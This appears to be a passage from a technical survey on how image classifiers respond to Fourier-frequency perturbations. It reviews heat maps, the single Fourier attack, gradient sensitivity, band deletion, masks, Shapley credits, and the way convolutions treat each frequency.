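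*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) runs 20 steps of PGD within the usual pixel limits, takes the Fourier transform of each perturbation, and plots the average magnitude at each frequency. The plots look like heat maps of how often each frequency alone causes an error, but their bright spots show which frequencies the attack perturbs most. Each plot is also rescaled to a maximum of 1, so a robust and a fragile network can look equally bright.

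### The single Fourier attack

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that alters a classifier's predictions on many images. Attackers usually find one by optimising every pixel value, with access to a model and to training images. Tsuzuku and Sato had a theoretical reason to expect that a single wave would work almost as well against convolutional networks. Their single Fourier attack has only two parameters, the wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies.

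The attacker runs the classifier on a batch of images and records the labels. For each pair of frequencies, the attacker adds the wave to the whole batch, clips the result, runs the classifier again, and records the fool ratio. The pair with the highest ratio becomes the attack. The attacker does not need the classifier's weights or scores, or the true labels. A 224 by 224 image has about 25,000 waves to try, compared with 150,528 pixel values in an unrestricted search. Nearby frequencies tend to have similar fool ratios, so Tsuzuku and Sato suggest Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next query, for attackers who cannot try every wave.

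The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, limited the largest pixel change to 10/255 and used one chosen frequency for each combination of network and dataset. The table gives the fool ratio, in per cent, for random noise within the same limit and for the wave at the chosen frequency.

| Network | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, wave | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, wave |
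|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5.0 | 63.3 | 13.0 | 83.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 8.1 | 82.3 | 26.4 | 93.7 |
| VGG | 6.8 | 72.2 | 25.9 | 95.8 |
| DenseNet | 5.4 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 72.3 |

The wave is slightly larger than the noise. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a typical size of 0.58ε per pixel, compared with 0.71ε for a wave of amplitude ε. This 22% difference in size can hardly explain a rise from 8% to 82%.

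Some networks were barely affected. On MNIST, even with a limit of 30/255, the wave changed fewer than 0.5% of the predictions made by LeNet, VGG and DenseNet. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it changed 91% of a Wide ResNet's predictions and none of a VGG network's.

When Tsuzuku and Sato added the full range of 255/255 to one pixel at a time and clipped the result, fool ratios were close to 0% in every setting. Comparing this with the wave is reasonable on CIFAR images, where the pixel change has a length of up to 1 per channel and the wave has a length of 0.89, though clipping shortens the pixel change unless the pixel was black. On ImageNet, the wave in their map was much longer than the pixel change, with an amplitude of 20/255 and a length of about 12, so its success may be due as much to its size as to its direction.

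For their main ImageNet test they went further and used one frequency for all images and all four networks. They set it against universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had optimised, taking the best available one for each network. These are the fool ratios in per cent:

| Perturbation, with its limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
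| Single wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Sign of the wave, 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Optimised perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Single wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

The optimised perturbation has a higher fool ratio than the plain wave on every network, by 11 to 19 percentage points, so Tsuzuku and Sato are generous in calling their results comparable. But the wave needs far less information and recovers most of the effect. "Sign of the wave" replaces every positive value with the limit and every negative value with minus the limit, which makes the perturbation about 1.4 times as long and adds further frequencies. This helped a lot on GoogLeNet and little elsewhere, and at 20/255 it slightly reduced the fool ratio on ResNet-50 and DenseNet.

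The optimised perturbations seem to exploit the same weakness. Tsuzuku and Sato plotted the perturbations' Fourier coefficients and found most of the energy at the low and middle frequencies at which ImageNet networks were also sensitive to single waves.

Yin and colleagues observed something similar at about the same time. Their waves of norm 15.7 could reduce an ImageNet network's accuracy to below 30%, and some waves of norm 24, with an amplitude of 0.15, reduced it to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

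### Choices that change a map

Two heat maps of the same network can look quite different, most obviously because the waves used to make them differ in size. Soklaski and colleagues measured the effect of size on Wide ResNets trained in several ways. One network had only the standard flips and crops, another had AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, and a third had a version of AugMix whose alterations included Fourier waves. The table gives the mean error on CIFAR-10 over all waves, in per cent, with the error for the worst wave in brackets.

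| Norm per channel | Flips and crops | AugMix | AugMix with waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 (83) | 12 (38) | 6 (8) |
| 2 | 46 (88) | 28 (83) | 9 (15) |
| 3 | 60 (90) | 42 (89) | 13 (27) |
| 4 | 68 (90) | 53 (90) | 19 (44) |

At norm 4, the worst wave raises the error of both of the first two networks to 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. At norm 1, AugMix reduces the worst-case error from 83% to 38%. Maps made only with large waves don't show such differences. The norm-40 maps in the appendix of Yin and colleagues are the extreme case, with errors of at least 95% over a large area around the centre. Even norm 1 is not small by the standards of pixel attacks, since the wave's amplitude is about 11/255.

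The last column needs careful interpretation because that network was trained with waves of norm 1 to 2. Soklaski and colleagues tested it with a phase they had kept out of training and with norms up to 4, so it had learned more than a fixed list of patterns. They leave open whether it also resists other universal perturbations.

The damage a wave does depends on its sign in each colour channel as well as its size. A wave with the same sign in red, green and blue adds light and dark stripes to the picture. If one sign differs, the stripes are coloured, but the norm is the same. Yin and colleagues drew the signs at random, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato used the same sign in all channels. Soklaski and colleagues tried both and found that same-sign waves did more damage at high frequencies, while waves with random signs did more at middle and low frequencies.

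They concluded that earlier maps had overlooked a class of weaknesses. With random signs, the AugMix network looked fairly robust, but with aligned signs its error reached 80% at some high frequencies, at a norm of only 2. Random signs can conceal this weakness because three of them all agree in only a quarter of cases. If aligned waves cause 80% error and coloured waves, whose signs differ, cause 10%, a map that draws new signs for each image shows an average of 27.5%, which hides the eightfold difference between them.

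Some maps show error and others show the fool ratio. Unlike the fool ratio, error includes mistakes on clean images, and adversarially trained networks usually make more of these. A map of error is therefore easier to interpret with the clean error rate beside it.

Readers can also misread these maps because papers arrange the frequencies differently. A standard Fourier transform puts the lowest frequency in a corner of the grid and the highest in the middle. Yin and colleagues shift the grid to put the lowest frequency at the centre, and most later papers do the same. Tsuzuku and Sato leave the highest frequency at the centre, so a bright centre in their maps means a weakness to fine patterns, while in those of Yin and colleagues it means a weakness to broad shading.

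Small samples make error maps noisy. If the true error rate in a cell is 50%, an estimate from 500 images has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Because of this noise, the highest measured error rate in a map also tends to overstate the true rate for that cell.

### Vision transformers, pruned networks and foundation models

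The 2018 and 2019 maps all concern networks that most laboratories have since replaced. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) used 1,000 ImageNet images to make heat maps for a vision transformer, ViT L-16, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the larger BiT. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. The median error rate across the cells of each map was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT and 7.6% for the transformer. At the 95th percentile, near the worst frequencies, the rates were 63.6%, 24.9% and 15.1%.

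Both ViT and BiT had trained on a larger dataset before ImageNet. Paul and Chen name that, along with network width, as a likely cause of these results, so the transformer design should not get all the credit. In another experiment in the same paper, ViT misclassified 17% of 1,000 unaltered images. Adding a wave should not cut its error to 7.6%, so the map's figures are probably closer to fool ratios than to plain error rates.

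*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) tests a ViT-B with the ImageNet settings of Yin and colleagues (norm 15.7, full validation set). Adversarial training on the high-frequency part of the images made this transformer more robust to the waves, especially at high frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) uses gradients to measure sensitivity to infinitesimal changes and finds an ordinary vision transformer sensitive to both middle and high frequencies, so the ordinary transformer's good results against large waves may not carry over to small ones.

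Researchers now mostly use the maps to diagnose new training methods. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the training of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns general image features without labels. The new version trains only on reduced-size, and therefore blurred, images for the first 75% of training, then on full-size images with random noise in one square patch. The paper compares its heat map with that of standard DINOv2, using 500 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The new version made clearly fewer errors at low to middle frequencies and fewer over much of the rest of the map, but more in a range between the middle and high frequencies.

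The map showed a weakness that an average score would have hidden, but it does not describe the DINOv2 model that Meta released. For the experiments on 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 50,000 images, while Meta trained its released models on more than a hundred million.

Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also used these maps to study pruning, which deletes most of a network's weights to make it smaller and faster. They removed 90% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the pruned network's map with the full network's. For each cell, they computed the rise in error as a percentage of the full network's error. They then averaged these percentages separately over low frequencies, where the two indices add up to at most 8 in absolute value, and over the remaining frequencies.

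| Pruning method | Low frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | 9.45% | 3.80% |
| HAP | 10.45% | 3.52% |
| AdaSAP | 12.46% | 15.29% |
| Ueno and colleagues | 1.94% | 0.13% |

Two of the older methods did more relative harm at low frequencies. By this measure, a rise from 10% to 11% error counts as much as one from 50% to 55%. The full network probably makes fewer mistakes at low frequencies, so a given percentage increase there may mean fewer additional errors. AdaSAP also raised the clean error from about 4% to 10%, so its poor map partly reflects a worse classifier overall. Ueno and colleagues found that their method also held up better on corrupted ImageNet pictures, but they left Fourier analysis at that image size to future work.

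Tests of large released models in 2026 have tended to use perturbations other than single-frequency ones. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how far everyday changes such as JPEG compression shift the internal representations of images in DINOv2 and CLIP. JPEG compression alters many frequencies at once, so its effects cannot be attributed to any one of them.

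*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) comes closer to a heat map. It tests models that answer questions about images by adding random noise with only low frequencies, only high frequencies, or the whole spectrum, at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255. About half the answers changed in every case, which counts against the idea that these models depend mainly on low frequencies. However, the frequency bands are much coarser than single waves. The noise formula also does not rescale the noise to its original norm after removing frequencies, so the low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations may have had different sizes.

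## Measuring sensitivity from gradients and from deleted or rearranged coefficients

Fourier heat maps require adding large waves to images and classifying many altered images. One backward pass per image gives the slope of the loss at every frequency, but this slope describes only very small changes. Deleting or rearranging coefficients can instead change an image beyond recognition. Gradients and coefficient experiments can identify different frequencies as important in the same network, because a classifier may get most of its accuracy from one band and be easiest to fool through another.

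### The gradient with respect to coefficients

Let g be the gradient of a score or loss f with respect to the pixels, and let c = Tx be the image's coefficients in an orthonormal basis. Since x = Tᵀc, raising coefficient k by a small amount t changes pixel j by T_kj t. The chain rule adds up the effects of these pixel changes:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_k}=\sum_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial c_k}=\sum_j T_{kj}\,g_j=(Tg)_k$$

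One therefore gets the slope for every coefficient by computing the pixel gradient and transforming it as if it were an image. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo prove this rule in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* for all unitary transforms (the complex counterpart of orthonormal transforms), including the DFT. They also prove that no other invertible linear transform obeys it.

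A linear classifier gives the four-pixel patch with brightness 90, 70, 50 and 30 a score of 2 × 90 + 0 × 70 + 1 × 50 − 1 × 30 = 200. Transforming the weights 2, 0, 1 and −1 gives the slope of the score along each of the four patterns.

| Pattern | Coefficient | Slope | Fall in score if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Left-right | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Top-bottom | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Checkerboard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

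Raising the left-right coefficient by 1 adds ½ to the left pixels and subtracts ½ from the right ones. The score rises by 2 × ½ + 1 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2, which matches the table.

The rule fails when the transform is unscaled. If software leaves out the factor ½, every coefficient doubles and its true slope halves, but transforming the gradient with the same code doubles the slope, so the result is four times the true value. For an unscaled DFT of a 32 by 32 channel, the result is 1,024 times the true value. This factor is the same at every frequency, so comparisons between frequencies are still valid.

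### Fourier-sensitivity

Krishnamachari and colleagues turn the rule into a profile of a classifier. For each image they average the loss gradient over the three colour channels, take its DFT, G, and group the coefficients into rings by their distance r from the zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. The Fourier-sensitivity of ring k is its share of the total power:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|G(u,v)|^2}$$

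The shares are averages over 1,000 validation images. They leave out the gradient's overall size, so a robust classifier and a fragile one can have identical profiles. Outer rings also contain more coefficients. In a 32 by 32 image, ring 1 has 8 and ring 15 has about 90, so a gradient with equal power at every frequency would give ring 15 more than ten times the share of ring 1. Averaging the colours can hide a weakness altogether. If the slope for a wave is +1 in red and −1 in green, the two cancel, although a red-green stripe pattern would change the score.

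Normally trained ImageNet classifiers were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, most of all to middle ones. InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, while ResNet-18 and BiT were sensitive across the spectrum, but less so at the highest frequencies. Normally trained classifiers were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to low frequencies on SVHN.

Image size could explain some of this. Sixteen cycles across the image is the highest frequency that a CIFAR-10 image can represent, but a fairly low frequency for ImageNet. Image size cannot explain all of it, because SVHN images are as small as CIFAR-10 images and gave the opposite result.

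Adversarial training moved the peak to low frequencies on every dataset and architecture tested. Adding Gaussian noise in training had a slight effect in the same direction. So did training on severely blurred, noisy or JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 images, and on Stylized-ImageNet, whose altered textures push networks to rely on shape.

The profiles agreed with tests that added single waves, in which the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier made most errors at middle to high frequencies and the SVHN classifier at low to middle ones. This is some evidence that gradients also predict sensitivity to larger changes, at least for these two networks.

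### Where slopes stop being a guide

A slope predicts the effect of a perturbation only if the classifier behaves like a linear function over that change. Many networks contain rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. At an input of −3, such a unit's slope is zero and a small change has no effect, but raising the input by 5 makes the unit output 2.

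Frequencies can also affect a score jointly. Suppose a score includes the product of two coefficients that are both zero in a particular image. The product's slope with respect to each coefficient is zero, and adding either wave alone leaves the product at zero, but adding both with size 1 raises the score by 1. Neither a gradient nor a heat map of that image would reveal this interaction.

One can instead make a larger change to one band and leave the rest alone. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) does this by interpolating the low, middle or high frequencies. It reports the low-frequency share of the total sensitivity, so that a network that responds weakly to every band is not mistaken for one biased toward simple patterns.

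Deletion is the largest change of this kind, and its effect depends on the coefficient's size as well as the slope. In the four-pixel example, deleting the flat pattern has three times the effect of deleting the left-right pattern, even though the left-right pattern has the steepest slope. An attacker with a small Euclidean budget would put most of it into the left-right pattern. Photographs have the same imbalance on a larger scale because their low-frequency coefficients are large.

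### Filtered images

The simplest deletion test removes high frequencies from the test images given to a trained classifier. Krishnamachari and colleagues kept only the Fourier coefficients within a given distance of the zero frequency. They also trained classifiers with a penalty on P_k outside a chosen range, which steers the gradient towards low or high frequencies. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 by the number of coefficients kept in each colour channel.

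| Training | All 1,024 | 377 | 149 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5 | 84.4 | 32.4 | 19.5 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 67.5 |
| Steered to low frequencies | 87.1 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| Steered to high frequencies | 93.5 | 76.4 | 34.5 | 25.1 |

One network reached 78.3% accuracy with 81 coefficients per channel, so these coefficients are evidently enough to classify most of the images. The ordinary network's 18.6% accuracy is therefore due to what it learned, not to a lack of information in the images.

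The gradient profile predicts the two best rows but not the last one. The network with its gradient concentrated at high frequencies did slightly better than the ordinary network on the two most heavily filtered sets, although by its gradient profile it should do worst when those frequencies are removed. In a similar test with MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, the gap at 149 coefficients was 52.2% to 27.6%. The gradient describes how the classifier responds near a complete image, and a heavily filtered image is far from complete.

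Measuring what information a band contains, rather than what an ordinary classifier uses from it, requires training on filtered images as well as testing on them. Yin and colleagues did this on ImageNet, with filters that kept a square of Fourier coefficients around either the lowest or the highest frequency. Classifiers trained and tested on only the low frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour, reached over 30% accuracy. Those given only the high frequencies reached about 50%, although the detail was nearly invisible until Yin and colleagues rescaled the pixels for display. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. These accuracies cannot be used to rank the bands, because each depends on the filter's cutoff, but they explain why ordinary training would pick up patterns that people cannot see.

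Patterns learned from high frequencies alone are of little use for classifying complete images. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a classifier on only the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy on complete images was about 15%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on the middle band gave about 33%.

Maiya and colleagues also changed only the training images. They divided the 64 block-DCT frequencies into four bands of 16 and set a random share of one band to zero. They trained 36 ResNet-18 classifiers per dataset, one for each combination of nine drop rates and four bands. Dropping 90% of the lowest-frequency band lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and 35 on ImageNet. Very high drop rates in the highest-frequency band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

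Even at a 90% drop rate, about four images in five keep at least one of the 16 lowest frequencies if the draw is fresh for each image, so the classifier is still trained on some of them. The lowest band also includes finer detail in larger images. A wave that repeats every four pixels belongs to this band, but it has 8 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image and 56 across an ImageNet image of 224 pixels. On ImageNet the lowest band therefore includes most of what a person would call detail. Maiya and colleagues attribute the differences to the datasets themselves, and report that the gradient patterns they measured were similar at other image sizes.

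### Learned masks

Filters like these have boundaries that the experimenter chose in advance. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, let an optimiser choose the frequencies. They freeze a trained network and multiply every Fourier coefficient of its input by an adjustable weight. The grid of weights is the mask M, and the filtered image is x̄. The optimiser minimises

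$$\sum_x e^{[L(h(\bar x),y)-L(h(x),y)]^2}+\lambda\|M\|_1$$

The first term increases if filtering raises or lowers the loss, and the second pushes weights towards zero. This leaves a small set of frequencies with which the network performs as before.

The networks were versions of VGG11, a convolutional network, trained on 4,710 greyscale images from five ImageNet classes. After adversarial training, masks fitted to the whole validation set shifted towards low frequencies, but more in some directions than in others. Averaging over rings of equal frequency would hide this difference. Training on rescaled images also shifted the masks towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images shifted them towards high frequencies.

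Masks fitted to single images kept very few frequencies. The masked images looked like patches of texture that people could not recognise, but the network's accuracy did not fall. When Karantzas and colleagues kept only the frequencies that the mask had removed, people could recognise the picture and accuracy dropped by about 45%. They had fitted masks only to images that the network classified correctly, so it still got roughly half of them right without the frequencies that the mask kept. Those frequencies are sufficient for the network to classify the image correctly, but other sets may be sufficient too.

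The fitting procedure also had access to the network and the true label, much as an attack does. That may partly explain why a linear classifier could predict an image's class from its mask alone. Applying the clean image's mask to an adversarial version of the same image restored the original accuracy, but this is not a defence, because computing the mask requires the clean image.

### Dividing the credit between bands

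When two bands help only in combination, deleting them one at a time counts their joint contribution twice. Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, divide it. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, apply them to eight frequency bands in a method called I-ASIDE. For every set S of bands, they delete the others and compute

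$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x_S)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x_\varnothing)\big]$$

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, x_S is the image with only the bands in S, and x_∅ has none. A band's credit is the average increase in v when it joins the others, over all orders of joining.

Suppose the low band alone gives a gain of 1, the high band alone gives 0, and both together give 3. The low band adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 2. The high band adds 0 or 2, so its credit is 1, and the two credits add up to the total gain of 3. Eight bands require 256 filtered versions of each image, and Luo and colleagues used 200 images per classifier. Many of these versions look unlike anything in the training data, so the credit also includes the effect of unfamiliar images on the classifier's output.

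Luo and colleagues then combine the eight credits into a robustness score that gives the lowest band the most weight. They reason that the strong low-frequency signal in photographs is harder for a perturbation to overwhelm. Across ImageNet networks, the score correlated with error on corrupted images and with the effects of PGD and a simpler gradient attack. The attacks had perturbation limits of 0.1 to 0.2, at least six times the usual 4/255.

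That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Luo and colleagues chose the rate at which the weights decline (0.75 per band) to maximize it. The formula also takes an absolute value, so a classifier that used only the highest band would score more than half as much as one that used only the lowest. It would also score higher than one that used all bands equally, when it should score lower.

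The credits themselves are more informative. Untrained networks had nearly uniform credits. In networks trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the credits became more uniform again as the share of random training labels increased. Vision transformers clustered together and got more from low frequencies than most convolutional networks did. Krishnamachari and colleagues found a steep gradient at a vision transformer's middle and high frequencies, which is compatible with this result because the bands that supply most of the evidence need not be those where small changes affect the score most.

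Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, looks for a theoretical link between frequency and sensitivity. A function's Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. For a classifier score f with Fourier transform f̂, under suitable conditions,

$$K\le\int 2\pi\|\zeta\|\,|\hat f(\zeta)|\,d\zeta$$

The frequency ζ describes how quickly the score rises and falls as the input moves through the space of all images, which is different from a frequency within an image. For example, if c is the coefficient of the lowest-frequency wave in an image, the score sin(100c) has a very high frequency in ζ, although it depends only on a low image frequency. Another lemma in the thesis equates the two kinds of frequency to bound the effect of deleting a band of image frequencies, but the theorem does not justify that step.

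Luo's experiments do not depend on the lemma. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images tended to have a larger Lipschitz constant when the images retained more high frequencies. This trend appeared both in the steepest gradient on 500 validation images and in an upper bound computed from the network's weights. Training on high frequencies alone gave steeper gradients than training on low frequencies alone. Scale could explain some of this difference, since high-frequency images are faint and a network has to amplify them to tell the classes apart.

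### Shuffled coefficients

Harel, Rosner and colleagues (2026), in *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial*, rearranged coefficients without deleting any. They divided the Fourier grid into small squares and shuffled the coefficients inside each square, using the same shuffle for every image. They moved mirror partners together so that the pixel values stayed real. For the pixel version of the test, they transformed the shuffled coefficients back into pixels rather than shuffling the pixels themselves.

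They trained new networks on the shuffled data in each case, so the results show what a network can learn rather than how an existing classifier reacts to shuffling. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy, in per cent, on subsets of ImageNet.

| Shuffle | Input to the network | 10 classes | 30 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pixels | 94.2 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| None | Coefficients | 74.2 | 61.4 | 44.7 |
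| 5 by 5 squares | Pixels | 80.4 | 66.5 | 54.5 |
| 5 by 5 squares | Coefficients | 76.6 | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| 8 by 8 squares | Pixels | 73.2 | 58.4 | 43.3 |
| 8 by 8 squares | Coefficients | 75.6 | 62.2 | 47.0 |

A fixed shuffle is itself an orthonormal transform, so it preserves all the information, but the pixel networks still lost between 14 and 39 points. After the shuffle, the neighbouring pixels that a convolutional filter combines no longer belong to the same edge or texture. The coefficient networks' inputs had no such neighbours to begin with. These networks overtook the pixel networks for 8 by 8 squares but not for 5 by 5.

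The coefficient version of CCT, a compact transformer with convolutional layers, was more accurate than the pixel version for both sizes of square. But shuffling also reduced its accuracy, from 46.7% to 36.6% on 100 classes with 8 by 8 squares.

Krishnamachari and colleagues tested classifiers trained on intact pictures by cutting CIFAR-10 test images into quarters and rearranging them. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 66.5% for the ordinary network and from 81.6% to 45.2% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's larger fall is consistent with its greater dependence on low frequencies, which describe the layout of the whole picture.

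### Amplitude and phase

All the deletions so far remove a coefficient's amplitude and phase together. A hybrid image separates their effects by combining the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. *PhaseCLIP* (2026) recounts that people recognise the picture that supplied the phases, because phase determines where edges appear. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which convolutional networks gave amplitude more weight than people do.

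*The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (Garity, Fel and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 150 vision models on hybrids made from 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The more accurate a model was on normal images, the more it relied on phase, and transformers relied on it more than convolutional networks did. The best models reached only about half of human performance. Models that relied more on phase also tended to classify by shape when shape and texture conflicted.

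These hybrids are large perturbations. Replacing the phase of a coefficient of amplitude a with an unrelated one moves the coefficient by a squared distance of 2a² on average. Leaving out overall brightness, the Euclidean distance between the hybrid and the original is therefore about 1.4 times the original's norm. The test shows what a model uses to recognise a picture, but does not measure how well the model withstands slight changes of phase.

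Garity and colleagues also took the Fourier transform of attribution maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a prediction, and found that more accurate models had maps with lower frequencies. They conclude that better models rely more on low-frequency features. However, a map's frequencies may differ from those of the image features the model used. For example, a smooth patch of high values over some grass gives the map low frequencies, even if the model was responding to individual blades.

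### Attention in vision-language models

Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, try to predict which corruptions will disturb a model that answers questions about images. Such a model divides the picture into patches and computes attention weights, which set how much each patch contributes when the model processes the words of the question. Bucarelli and colleagues take the DFT of this map of weights and record the share of power W(ω) in each frequency band ω. They compute the power ΔF(ω) of the difference between the corrupted and the clean image in the same number of bands, and multiply:

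$$S=\sum_\omega W(\omega)\,\Delta F(\omega)$$

A high S should mean a large change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The correlation between S and this change was between 0.26 and 0.42 in four runs with two sizes of Qwen3-VL, each with 500 images and 78 corruptions. It was 0.34 for a smaller model from another family.

Part of this comes from the size of the corruption, since a stronger corruption raises every ΔF(ω), and therefore S, whatever the attention map looks like. Bucarelli and colleagues removed that effect by also comparing different questions about the same image under the same corruption. The correlations were then 0.14 to 0.38, so the attention map provides some information of its own, though it accounts for at most about 15% of the variation.

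It is less clear that the information concerns matching frequencies. On one dataset the attention map has only 12 by 16 patches and can hold at most 8 cycles across its longer side, while an image 400 pixels wide can hold 200. Bands with the same number therefore cover different frequencies. When Bucarelli and colleagues measured the corruption in the model's internal image features instead of the pixels, the correlation became negative, between −0.31 and −0.38.

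### Useful bands and fragile bands

A band is useful if a classifier's accuracy depends on it, and fragile if small changes within it alter predictions. Deletion tests, masks and Shapley values measure usefulness. Gradients measure fragility to very small changes, and heat maps measure fragility to a single large wave. Attacks restricted to a band come closest to measuring its worst-case fragility.

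| Test | Trained on altered images? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier-sensitivity | No | Which bands are most fragile to tiny changes, relative to one another |
| Band deleted from test images | No | Whether this classifier needs the band |
| Training and test images filtered alike | Yes | Whether the band contains enough to classify by |
| Band dropped in training only | Yes | Whether the band is useful for learning |
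| Fourier mask | No | One set of frequencies that is enough for this classifier |
| I-ASIDE credits | No | How much each band adds to correct predictions |
| Shuffled coefficients | Yes | Whether the architecture depends on the order of its inputs |
| Phase swap | No | Whether phase or amplitude decides the label |
| Attention overlap | No | A weak prediction of fragility to a given corruption |

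## Why convolutional networks are sensitive to particular frequencies

In heat maps of convolutional networks, the waves that change many predictions tend to cluster at neighbouring frequencies. Researchers have looked for the cause in the architecture, the training and the data. A convolution does not mix waves of different frequencies, gradient descent can lead to classifiers that use few frequencies, and the details that distinguish the classes lie in different frequency bands in different datasets. These explanations are compatible, and the experiments support a role for each.

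### Convolution acts on each wave separately

Take a row of four pixels and a convolution that doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours. If the row wraps around, so that the first and last pixels are neighbours, the convolution multiplies the row by the matrix

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0&-1\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\-1&0&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of C is the row above it moved one place to the right, which makes C a circulant matrix. Fourier waves pass through it with their shape intact:

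| Input wave | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 2 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 4 |

The waves are therefore eigenvectors of C, and the gains are its eigenvalues. This holds for every circulant matrix. Moving the complex wave with u cycles by k pixels only multiplies it by a constant, and a convolution is a weighted sum of moved copies. With kernel weights w_k and N pixels, the gain is

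$$g(u)=\sum_k w_k\,e^{2\pi iuk/N}$$

A complex gain shifts the wave as well as rescaling it. Because the waves are perpendicular, a mixture of them never has a larger gain than its most amplified wave. In the example, a perturbation of length 1 produces an output change of length 4 if it is the alternating wave, but 2.4 if it changes a single pixel.

Tsuzuku and Sato extend this argument to images and to the usual parts of a convolutional network. With several channels, each frequency has a matrix of gains instead of a single number, and this matrix mixes channels but not frequencies. For a layer with three colour channels as input and 64 output channels, the matrix is 64 by 3. The most amplified input is still a single wave, but its strength and phase can differ between colours. Tsuzuku and Sato's single Fourier attack gives all three colours the same wave, so it may miss a more damaging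 colour mixture at the same frequency.

When linear layers are stacked, their matrices multiply at each frequency. Three copies of the example convolution have gains of 0, 8 and 64, so the gain for the fastest wave is eight times that for the middle ones, compared with twice for a single copy. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, raises each gain in the example by 1. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, so it does not mix frequencies either.

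Strides mix different frequencies. A layer with stride 2 keeps every second output in each direction, so the sequences 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, −1, 1, −1 both become 1, 1. On a 32 by 32 image, such a layer merges frequencies in groups of four, for example (3,5), (19,5), (3,21) and (19,21). The most amplified input is then a mixture of the waves in one group. Average pooling has the same effect, since it is a convolution with a stride.

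All these results assume wrap-around edges and no nonlinear steps. A rectified linear unit turns 1, −1, 1, −1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, which is half the alternating wave plus half the constant one. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group, turns both the alternating wave and its negative into 1, 1. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that max-pooling made LeNet and DenseNet more resistant to their attack, but they did not test this. VGG also has max-pooling layers but had the highest fool ratio on CIFAR-100.

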